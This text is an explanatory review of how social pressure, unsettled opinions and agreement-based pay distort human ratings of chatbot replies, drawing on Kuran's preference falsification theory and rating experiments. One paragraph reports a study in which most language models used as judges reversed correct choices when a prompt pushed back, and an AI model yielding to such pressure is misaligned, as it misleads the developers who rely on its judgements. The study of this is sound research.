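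### Anonymous raters, pseudonymous posters and named users

Even a modest difference in willingness to speak can noticeably change how common a view appears. The table below shows how common a view held by 40% of people would appear if everyone knew which side was larger. The figures for the two correlations use the same conversion as before, and the Reddit figures are unadjusted.

| Evidence | Minority who speak | Majority who speak | Expressed share of the 40% view |
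|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of 0.10 | 45% | 55% | 35% |
| Family, friends or neighbours, on issues people experience directly (0.34) | 33% | 67% | 25% |
| Reddit comments | 28% | 47% or 53% | 28% or 26% |
| Reddit upvotes | 65% | 83% | 34% |

An anonymous rater is most like a Reddit member deciding whether to upvote. The evidence suggests that most such raters will record their real opinion, with a small bias towards the view they think is popular and little or no bias on questions without a moral side. However, *Silence in the crowd*, a qualitative study of an online review system, found that fear of isolation made members less willing to voice neutral and negative reviews. A rater must also believe that nobody who matters can trace her answers, so hiding her name from the public is not enough if her employer can look up her ratings.

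The Reddit survey predicts a stronger effect for people who post under a lasting pseudonym. On a contested political subject, people who feel outnumbered will post about half as often as people who feel they are in the majority, and a view held by 40% may appear to be held by only a little over a quarter. Some of the missing opinions will be posted from other accounts. For eleven viewpoints, participants who would not comment from their main account preferred to use a throwaway, a temporary account under a different pseudonym.

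Named users should be most likely to stay silent when their message will remain visible for years to friends, relatives or neighbours who disagree. Among strangers, the average correlation of 0.10 is a better guide to the strength of the effect, and users who care strongly about the issue may speak anyway.

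## Preference falsification: Kuran's theory

Timur Kuran's theory describes people who go beyond keeping quiet and claim to want something they do not. He introduced the term preference falsification in his 1987 article "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice", where he argued that a widely disliked policy can look popular. In the article's model, each person has a private preference between two alternatives, declares a preference publicly, and feels pressure to conform. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Kuran used the model to explain why India's caste system had lasted. He wrote about revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) and *Now out of Never* (1991), and brought the work together in a book, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

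Kuran calls the preference a person shows to others a public preference. In his 1989 article, he uses the position the person would take in a secret ballot as a practical test for the private preference behind it.

Kuran also distinguishes "public opinion", the distribution of the preferences that people show to others, from "private opinion", the distribution of their private preferences. Most people use "public opinion" to mean what the public really thinks, which is closer to Kuran's private opinion. A show of hands measures public opinion, while an anonymous survey tries to measure private opinion. Chatbot ratings measure public opinion unless the raters were confident that nobody could trace their answers.

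### What a person weighs

In Kuran's book, people weigh three things when they choose a public preference. The first is the decision the group will eventually make. The second is their reputation, because others will reward or punish them for their stand. The third is some satisfaction from speaking truthfully, which they lose when they pretend.

In the 1989 article, a rational citizen considers only the personal consequences of taking sides and treats the outcome as given, because one person has almost no influence on whether a government falls. The same reasoning applies to a rater whose answer is one of a hundred thousand, but it applies poorly when three raters judge the same reply and the majority decides, because one rater can easily change the result.

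What remains is a trade-off between reputation and integrity. Let x be a person's private position, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people she expects to back the opposition publicly. Kuran writes the value of each choice as

backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational benefit of each side. Both increase with that side's public support, because a side's supporters do the rewarding. N is the benefit of integrity, and it increases as the declared position gets closer to the private one. So she backs the opposition when

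N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S)

The left side is what she gains in integrity by dissenting, and the right side is what she loses in reputation.

Kuran leaves the functions general, but a simple case shows how they work. If integrity and reputation count equally and both increase linearly, the condition reduces to S > 1 − x. Somebody at 0.8 will dissent once more than 20% of people do, and somebody at 0.6 once more than 40% do. If reputation counts twice as much as integrity, the person at 0.8 waits for 35%, and even the most committed opponent, at 1, waits for 25%. Nobody would go first, so open dissent disappears although no one's opinion has changed.

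The integrity term distinguishes Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join a revolution as soon as they expect to gain from it. If Tullock were right, Kuran argues, the Shah of Iran's supporters should have all deserted him at once when he was clearly losing. Many did switch, but some held out at great risk even after his fall. Kuran thinks they did so because they would have found it hardest to pretend. They resemble Noelle-Neumann's hard core, but Kuran's model predicts them without a later addition to the theory.

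Everyone in the model ends up backing either the government or the opposition. This simplification leaves out the option of saying nothing, which matters for ratings.

### Ten people and one threshold

A person's threshold is the level of public dissent at which they switch sides. *Now out of Never* uses thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Kuran gives an example of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 dissents whatever the others do, which brings open dissent to 10%. Everyone else has a threshold of at least 20%, so dissent stays at 10%.

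Then a small event, perhaps a bad experience in a government office, lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%. She joins, which makes two dissenters. That is enough for the other person at 20%, whose switch brings in the person at 30%, and so on. Dissent stops at 90% because the last person's threshold is 100%.

The average threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%, but the number of recorded dissenters has risen from one in ten to nine. If the other person at 20% had been at 30% instead, dissent would have stopped at two people. How far dissent spreads depends on whether the thresholds are spaced closely enough for each new dissenter to bring in the next. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes ten agents whose thresholds fall into two clusters, and the process stalls permanently at five.

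Two groups with nearly identical private opinions can leave very different records. Private opinion can also shift a long way without any public sign. In one case Kuran graphed in 1989, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) has come to support the opposition completely, but all of them still back the government in public because they expect everybody else to. In another, the same people can end up with no open dissent or with 80% dissenting, depending on whether they expect less or more than half of the population to dissent.

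Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. The theory predicts such misjudgments, but analysts also fail to foresee events in which nobody has hidden anything, so the surprise alone is weak evidence for it.

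Like a spiral of silence, a cascade requires people to learn what others are saying publicly. Raters who work alone may still falsify their answers because they fear a reviewer, but they cannot be encouraged by another rater's honesty if they never see that rater's answers.

### Behaviour that looks similar

Several other kinds of behaviour can lead to the same recorded answer, or the same missing answer. A rater might privately find a chatbot's joke about a religion harmless while working on a project that asks whether such jokes are offensive.

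| Behaviour | Example | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | She marks the joke as offensive because she is afraid of what a reviewer will think of her. | A false answer |
| Self-censorship | She skips the question. | Nothing |
| Strategic voting | She has to rank three jokes. She expects her favourite to lose, so she puts her second choice first to keep the third from winning. | A false ranking, but without social pressure |
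| Tactful lying | A trainee wrote the joke. She tells him it is very funny, though she finds it dull, because he looks discouraged. | A false compliment, if anyone records it |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most of her colleagues also find the joke harmless, but each of them thinks the others are offended. | True or false answers, depending on what they do about it |
| Sincere conversion | A colleague explains why the joke would hurt believers. She comes to agree and changes her rating. | A true answer |

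Kuran excludes strategic voting from preference falsification because a voter alone in a booth has no audience to please. He also excludes charitable lies, such as hiding bad news from a dying patient, because the liar is not trying to hide a preference. In practice, tact is hard to separate from falsification because people are often kind partly to be thought kind. A rater who praises a trainee might also be worried about seeming harsh.

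Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief, whereas preference falsification is something a person does. Each can cause the other. Raters who aren't offended by a joke but think their colleagues are have a reason to mark it as offensive, and those ratings give the colleagues a reason to think the raters are offended.

Conversion is the hardest of these to distinguish from falsification in the data. When a rater changes her answer after one of GlobalLogic's consensus meetings, the record is the same whether her colleague convinced her or pressured her until she gave in. Asking her again later, in private, would help, since she should keep the new answer if she was convinced. But this would not catch a slower process that Kuran describes. People who falsify a preference often also misstate what they know, to make the stated preference believable. Others then never hear the objections and may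 come to support the approved view sincerely.

### Missing answers and false answers

The spiral of silence mainly removes data, while preference falsification replaces true data with false data, so a rater who falsifies distorts the record more than one who stays silent. Silence is also easier to notice, because a developer can count skipped questions and compare the rate across topics. A false answer looks just like an honest one, and forcing raters to answer every question may produce more false answers.

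The two theories also predict different outcomes. In Noelle-Neumann's account, the losing side shrinks towards its hard core. In Kuran's, a small event can set off a cascade back towards the losing side, because the people who gave in still privately agree with it.

### A vote at Berkeley

To measure how common each behaviour is, a researcher needs private and public answers from comparable people. Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, report an experiment of this kind with 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students voted on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's collegiate sports, and they knew the totals would go to the chancellor's office. About 80% said voting in favour was the more socially acceptable choice.

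The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups. One group voted anonymously, while students in another knew that the rest of their group would receive a spreadsheet with everyone's name and vote.

| | Anonymous vote | Public vote |
|---|---|---|
| Against the proposal | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| In favour | 34.9% | 40.0% |
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% |

Opponents won the anonymous vote but lost the public one. Students were randomly assigned to vote publicly or anonymously, so publicity very probably caused the difference. Most of the drop in opposition came from students abstaining rather than voting in favour. For every hundred students, the public vote had about twenty fewer votes against, fifteen more abstentions and five more votes in favour.

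Those five are the best estimate of falsification here, but with about a hundred students in each group, a difference of five points could easily arise by chance. It is also a net figure, so the true number may be higher. If some students who favoured the proposal abstained in public to keep their names off a list, more than five others must have switched to replace them. Kuran's model has no option to abstain, which was the main thing these students did.

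The experiment also comes close to measuring thresholds. Students in a third group could set a minimum share of voters who had to agree with them before their vote was made public. The median minimum was 45% among students who voted in favour and 75% among those who voted against. Opponents were a slight majority of voters in this group, but only 29.7% of them had set a minimum low enough for their names to appear. Kuran's thresholds are slightly different, because they depend on how many people have already dissented openly. The results still support his assumption that people differ widely in how much support they need before they state their view publicly, and that those with a stigmatised view need more.

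### Saudi men and their neighbours

A view can seem unpopular when it isn't, and people may act on that mistaken impression. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of thirty from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

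The researchers told half the men the true number, then offered every man either a gift card or a subscription for his wife to a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the service. Hearing it raised this share by nine percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, 6% of wives whose husbands had not heard the number had applied for a job outside the home. The share was ten percentage points higher among wives whose husbands had heard it. The researchers could not establish whether more of the wives were working.

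Some of these men had evidently held back because they believed that others disapproved. Their pluralistic ignorance had practical consequences, but it is not clear that many of them had falsified their preferences. In a further survey, a large share of respondents said that they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who rarely discussed it had the largest misperceptions. Silence could have caused this mistake without anyone pretending to oppose women's work.

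The researchers also checked whether the anonymous answers were honest. In a national survey, 82% of men agreed with the statement when asked directly. A list experiment, which hides each person's answer inside a count, gave an estimate of 80%, so the men do not seem to have pretended to be more liberal than they were. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about the effect on families. Agreement with a general statement may therefore not extend to everything it seems to imply.

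### Little falsification in Russia

Under Kuran's theory, one would expect to find falsification in authoritarian countries, and Russian approval ratings seem an obvious candidate. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments from early 2015 to test whether Russians were lying to pollsters about Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. According to Columbia's school of public affairs (SIPA), Frye put the share of people who were not being honest at 6 to 7% in one experiment and 8 to 9% in a repeat.

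Even this may be too high, because the list method itself seems to lower estimates of support. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes a check in which the researchers asked about Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no reason to be careful about. The list method still put Castro's support nine points lower than the direct question did, a gap about as large as the one for Putin.

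The same problem affects the team's later work. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye and colleagues found that support for Putin between late 2020 and mid-2022 looked 10 to 20 points lower in list experiments than in opinion polls, but after similar checks they called the results ambiguous. List experiments also cannot reveal the opinions of people who distrust the survey so much that they would hide their views whatever the method. Still, the 2015 results are evidence against the assumption that repression always produces large-scale lying.

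### Whether the theory can be wrong

The writer Tom Slee thinks the theory explains too much. He argues in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their discontent looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. Observers can diagnose falsification only after the regime falls, and until then they can attribute almost any opinion to people who have not expressed it. Slee thinks Kuran does this himself when he treats American support for affirmative action as hiding widespread private misgivings.

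In 1995, long before Slee's essay, Kuran argued that his theory makes a refutable claim. He said that widespread preference falsification makes further surprise revolutions inevitable, and that a theory which accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong. This makes part of his theory testable, but it does not answer Slee's objection. Revolutions might be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to hidden preferences, so another surprise would not show that people had been hiding their preferences.

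A better answer to Slee's objection comes from Kuran's own definition of a private preference as what a person would choose in a secret ballot. A researcher can hold such a ballot and compare it with a public vote, without waiting for an uprising. At Berkeley the two results differed greatly. In Russia the nearest equivalent found little difference, so the idea can fail in a particular case. The objection still applies where nobody has made such a comparison, which includes most chatbot ratings.

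Cascades are harder to test than falsification, because a researcher would need to know people's thresholds before anything happened, and it is too late to ask afterwards. In a summary of the 1991 article, Shelli Gimelstein (2013) notes Kuran's point that people who join late tend to claim they were always opposed, which is falsification in the opposite direction. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), a mathematical study of sudden shifts, acknowledges that such models are hard to validate with real data. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulation, which can show what follows from Kuran's assumptions but not whether people behave that way.

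Slee also doubts the assumption that dissent becomes safer as it grows. He points out that the Tiananmen Square protest did not, and people may join a large protest because it matters more. The assumption is more plausible among raters, because a firm can replace one dissenter more easily than half its workforce. A researcher could also test the cascade among raters by asking a group for their thresholds in advance, as at Berkeley, calculating where dissent should stop spreading, and then letting them see one another's answers.

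## When a rater has no settled preference to hide

Kuran's theory assumes that people already have a private preference when somebody asks for it, but a rater may have none. She may never have thought about how a chatbot should answer whether a particular singer is a good role model, yet the form still requires a score. If she makes one up, she isn't hiding a preference, and giving her more privacy would not reveal one.

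### Answers without opinions

The American political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey answers don't reflect a settled opinion. He studied people who answered the same political questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else tossed a coin, only six in 20 would have had a fixed opinion, and half of the other 14 would have matched by chance, bringing the total to 13.

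Changes of mind probably don't explain the inconsistency, because people's first and second answers predicted their third answers about equally well. If opinions had been gradually shifting, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Bad wording is also an unlikely explanation, because people who had shown a particular interest in a subject answered the same questions much more consistently.

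Converse called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people express them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Wanting to avoid looking ignorant is a response to social pressure, so a non-attitude can involve some pretence. But this isn't preference falsification, because the person is pretending to have an opinion, not concealing a different one.

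### Preferences people build on the spot

People can also work out a preference while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino that offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

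Slovic argues that people focus on the possible winnings when they set a price but give more weight to the odds when they choose. Both answers are sincere, and neither contradicts an earlier preference, so this is not falsification either. Economists who tried to discredit the finding reproduced it instead. Others eventually eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

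Developers collect both scores and choices, so the format of the question could affect which reply raters favor. Slovic claims that people construct their preferences only when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types, each of which calls for a different response from the developer:

- **Non-attitudes** contain no information about the rater's values. The developer should exclude them or give them less weight.
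- **Constructed preferences** contain some information but depend on the context. The developer should ask the question in a better way and interpret the answers cautiously.
- **Measurement artefacts** result from confusion or inattention. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect real values or tastes, even if the rater is still somewhat unsure. The developer should train on them.

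The researchers looked for these types in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. The researchers found 136 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 70 of these pairs, the prompts were identical but the replies differed, so the different scores may have been reasonable. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, reply and model, and their scores differed by an average of 35 points.

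They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral reply, which could seem either balanced or evasive, about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and scored it 87 one time and 54 the other.

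This sample is small, and because it contains only inconsistent ratings, it cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or set tasks did. Only four cases concerned contested values, where raters have the most reason to hide what they think. The study shows that people can rate a greeting almost at random, but it provides very little evidence about whether they have settled views on religion or politics.

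In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers treated three pairs of prompts as the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 comparisons and within 15 points in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version. However, only one researcher had judged which prompts were equivalent, and the first reactor prompt's average rating was 15 points higher, so raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts.

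Ratings seem to be more stable on some questions than on others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where their original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

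In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, raters judged how similar two replies were. When a rater scored the same pair again, the scores never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet raters often disagreed with each other about how similar the replies were in meaning. Disagreement between raters therefore does not show that they lack settled opinions.

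### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that excluding the less consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They measured consistency without repeated ratings, by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. A person whose ratings vary as much within themes as across them may be answering haphazardly. But someone who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones on the same theme could show a similar pattern.

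To find the majority judgment, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. According to an appendix, 17 judgments changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The researchers do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent ratings bias the results towards leniency. Another possibility is that some raters mark anything doubtful as harmful because it seems the safer answer. They would look consistent, so the filter would keep them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

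### Choices that somebody secretly swapped

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when they are credited with the wrong choice, as they might be expected to if they had a settled preference between two replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each picked the better reply in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the website showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They pointed out the mistake in only 9% of the 200 swaps.

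The 91% figure doesn't measure how many ratings are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and nobody swaps choices in ordinary rating work. The participants may still have had a preference. In 34.5% of the swaps, their reasons matched the reply they had originally chosen. In 21%, their reasons matched the swapped reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. The participants could no longer see the two replies side by side, so some may have forgotten which they had picked.

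Nine other people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures. Participants' pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it. The researchers concluded that people often detect a swap but hesitate to report it.

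Wu argues that this distinction makes no difference to the developer, who gets the same data either way. But it affects the remedy. Raters who notice a mistake and keep quiet are censoring themselves, and making it easier to object might help them.

Wu also tested whether AI judges would be more reliable. Fifteen language models chose between the replies in 200 pairs, and Wu then challenged their choices. When the challenge calmly attributed the wrong choice to the model, nine of the fifteen almost always corrected it. When it named the right choice but said that the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error affected the test for the other two.)

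None of the fifteen models is among today's strongest, and developers who collect AI ratings don't normally argue with the judge. The test shows that an opinion in the prompt can easily change an AI rating, but not that the AI ratings developers already use have this bias.

### What unstable answers do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin by which a small model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one. For a larger model, the margin halved when 32.6% were swapped. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is how often the reward model gives the chosen reply a higher score. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

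The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the two measures differ. Suppose 90% of raters prefer reply a, which gives it a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, reply a wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, and its lead falls by more than half, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Accuracy is unaffected because reply a still has the higher score.

Random errors therefore weaken a majority but do not reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. For example, if one label in six is swapped at random, a 60% majority still gets 57% of the answers. If only the majority falsifies its answers, and one in six of its members does so, the result is a tie.

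Wu's results also suggest that errors do more damage on close comparisons. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Raters' slight preferences are also the least stable, so real errors are probably most common on close comparisons.

### Telling the cases apart

A researcher can ask the same question again, reword it, or change who will see the answer. The table shows what should happen in each case.

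| Behind the answer | Repeating the question | Rewording it | Giving more privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The answer changes at random. | The answer changes at random. | The answer changes at random, with no overall shift. |
| Constructed preference | The answer may change if different considerations come to mind. | The answer often shifts with the wording. | The answer may shift if the audience had affected what came to mind. |
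| Self-censorship | The rater skips it again. | The rater skips it again, unless the new wording feels safer. | The rater answers. |
| Falsification | The rater repeats the false answer. | The rater repeats the false answer if the approved side is still obvious. | The answer moves towards the private preference. |
| Settled, sincere preference | The answer stays the same. | The answer stays the same. | The answer stays the same. |

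A rater who consistently falsifies her scores passes every test that leaves the social pressure unchanged. Suppose she privately thinks a reply deserves 70 but takes off 40 points whenever a reviewer might see her score. She records 30 on Monday and 30 again on Friday, so her scores look perfectly reliable. The missing 40 points show up only if she also rates the reply when she is sure no reviewer will see her score.

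Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee validity, since a rater can consistently misunderstand the criteria. But none of their four types describes a falsifier, so a falsifier's ratings would probably count as genuine preferences. Their suggestion of giving consistent raters more weight could make the problem worse. In the earlier example, six of ten raters prefer reply a, but three of those six record b. If sincere raters repeat their answers 70% of the time and falsifiers always do, weighting raters by consistency lowers the expressed share for a from 30% to 27%. Agreement between raters is no more reliable, because *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that they may all be making the same flawed assumptions.

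An answer that changes in private isn't conclusive evidence of falsification either, because a constructed preference may also depend on the audience. Falsification is more likely if a rater gives one stable answer in public and a different stable answer in private, however the researcher words the question. A rater who has no opinion but always picks the respectable answer would look just like a falsifier in public, but her private answers should be erratic rather than consistently on the other side.

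### Whether a public answer is any less real

If people construct their preferences when asked, a rater might construct one answer in front of a reviewer and another when alone. It would then seem arbitrary to call the private answer her real preference. Slovic similarly says of the two bets that the gap between people's prices and their choices does not mean that the choices are true and the prices are mistaken.

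This objection is good when the rater has never considered the question before. Her private answer may then depend as much on context as her public one, so a developer who obtained it would not have found a preference she had been hiding.

The objection is much weaker when a rater knows she is recording a view she does not hold. Some of the Berkeley students would make their votes public only if enough others agreed with them. Even if they had formed their view minutes earlier, they had a view and a separate plan for when to reveal it. By contrast, nothing suggests that the people in the casino were hiding anything.

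Some constructed answers also answer the question better than others. Slovic quotes the view that researchers who ask about values should act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". A rater who considers whether a joke would hurt believers has at least tried to judge the joke. If she considers only what her reviewer wants to hear, her answer is evidence about the reviewer instead.

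A rater may also come to believe the answers she gives publicly. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that immediately after a researcher presents a rejected option as people's choice, they like it more. Grassi and colleagues doubt some of the conclusions drawn from such experiments. But if the effect is real and lasts, a rater who keeps marking harmless jokes as offensive because of social pressure may come to find them offensive. A private test would then find no falsification, even though the pressure had produced her opinion.

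## Paid raters and the pressure to agree

A company that pays people to rate chatbot replies needs to tell careful ratings from careless ones. Most questions that still need a human rater have no answer key, so companies often compare each rater's answers with someone else's. Under agreement-based quality control, companies judge, pay or exclude raters by how often they match other raters or a reference answer. This gives a rater with a settled but unusual opinion a reason to hide it. The pressure is mostly financial, but it fits Kuran's account of preference falsification, because other people reward the rater for one answer and penalise her for another.

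### Screening tests and reference answers

Agreement can matter before a rater does any paid work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI's researchers chose their raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text and compared replies, and the researchers checked their answers against their own. They looked for about 75% agreement on each task, along with skill at answering delicate prompts, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. They also asked which cultural groups each candidate could spot sensitive speech about, because they wanted a team with broad knowledge.

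OpenAI has disclosed less in the several years since. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers set their models' values, found no further information on how the company selected raters for GPT-4 and later work.

Meta required closer agreement from candidates for rating work on *Llama 2* (2023). In one test, candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers. In another, they graded and ranked replies that members of Meta's team had already judged, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

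People who know a task well may not agree that often. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about which of two summaries was better only 73% of the time. Somebody with a 73% chance of matching Meta's team on each question would pass the 31-question test about one time in twenty. Meta may have picked clearer questions, but if it did not, the test mainly selected people who shared the team's taste or could guess it.

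The checks can continue after hiring. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers re-examined at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. They did not require 100%, partly because it was unrealistic and expensive, and partly because it could have introduced their own biases, though a 90% rule carries some of the same risk.

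Other developers hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest using an existing reward model to find comparisons where one reply is almost certainly better, and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. They avoid contested comparisons because a rater who thinks carefully about a 50/50 question looks the same as one who guesses. Avoiding these comparisons also protects dissenters, since few people hold unusual views on the clearest cases. But the reward model was trained on earlier ratings, and if the people who gave them hid an opinion consistently enough, the model could assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

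Liu and colleagues tested such questions on 90 people. Raters who answered them all correctly also did better on the other questions, and the difference was larger than with the usual attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". However, doing better meant matching the labels already in the dataset, and both careful reading and conventional taste would help a rater do that.

Some recent projects don't require raters to agree with anyone else's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests and asked raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing. It removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Raters could pass with any opinion they could defend, but they knew that somebody might read their explanations.

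### Majority votes and exclusion

When several people rate the same item, developers often keep only the majority's answer. According to the technology site The Decoder, researchers who test AI models normally collect three to five ratings per example and take a majority vote. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that surprisingly little research has examined the effect of ignoring disagreement this way.

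A majority vote discards the minority's answers without penalizing the raters who gave them, but some projects also remove those raters. For *SherLIiC*, Schmitt and Schütze (2019) paid workers to judge whether one statement follows from another, for example whether a country that is annexing a place must be taking control of it. They excluded everyone who matched the majority less than 80% of the time and collected replacement answers until each item had at least five.

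In the finished dataset, individual answers matched the majority's 86.7% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that people can do the task reliably. Part of that agreement must come from the exclusions. The exclusion rule is easier to defend here than for chatbot replies, because questions about what follows from a sentence usually have a right answer.

*DynaSent* (2020), a dataset of sentences labeled for positive or negative sentiment, had a much looser rule. Its creators removed workers only if they disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. They thought this improved the labels, but acknowledged that they did not know why these workers disagreed and that removing them could introduce bias.

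In OpenAI's work on summaries, excluding workers with lower agreement did not improve the data, but combining workers' answers did. The most common answer among three workers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single worker. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of agreement without putting anyone's job at risk.

### What a dissenting rater earns

Suppose a rater has to label a joke about a religion as "offensive" or "not offensive". She privately thinks it is not offensive, but she expects 60% of her peers to say it is. The company compares her answer with that of one randomly chosen peer and pays her $1 if they match and nothing if they don't. She can expect to earn 60 cents by saying "offensive" and 40 cents by saying "not offensive", so answering honestly would cut her expected pay by a third.

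Economists and computer scientists call this payment rule output agreement. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic prove in *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) that it rewards honesty if every rater believes her own answer is also the most likely answer from a peer. People counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time will usually believe this. Someone disappointed by a highly rated product may not, because she might think she was unlucky and that most other buyers are happy.

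A rater who privately favours A loses nothing by being honest. The rule therefore shifts answers only towards whichever one people expect to be popular, so the errors do not cancel out.

A cutoff can be harsher than a payment for each match. Suppose a firm dismisses raters who match their peers less than 80% of the time. On three-quarters of her items, our rater has ordinary opinions and matches 90% of the time. On the rest, which are contested, she matches 40% of the time if she is honest and 60% if she gives the answer she expects to be popular. Her overall rate is 77.5% if she is honest and 82.5% if she isn't. To keep her job, she has to misreport her opinion on some of the contested items.

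### Paying more for rare answers

Faltings and colleagues designed the Peer Truth Serum to remove this incentive. It still pays only for a match, but it divides the payment by how common the answer has been in the past. If earlier raters called 70% of similar jokes offensive, a match on A pays 1/0.7 and a match on B pays 1/0.3. Our rater's expected earnings are now:

saying A: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86

saying B: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

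Honesty now pays better, even though she still expects most people to disagree with her. She thinks 40% of her peers will say B about this joke, while the payment for B is based on the 30% that the record would suggest.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Before they see the joke, all raters expect the same mix of answers, and the published frequencies are close to that expectation.
- Holding an opinion makes a rater raise her estimate of how common it is, and by a larger proportion than for any other answer. Here, favouring B raises her estimate for B from 30% to 40%.
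- Her peers answer honestly, and raters do not collude.
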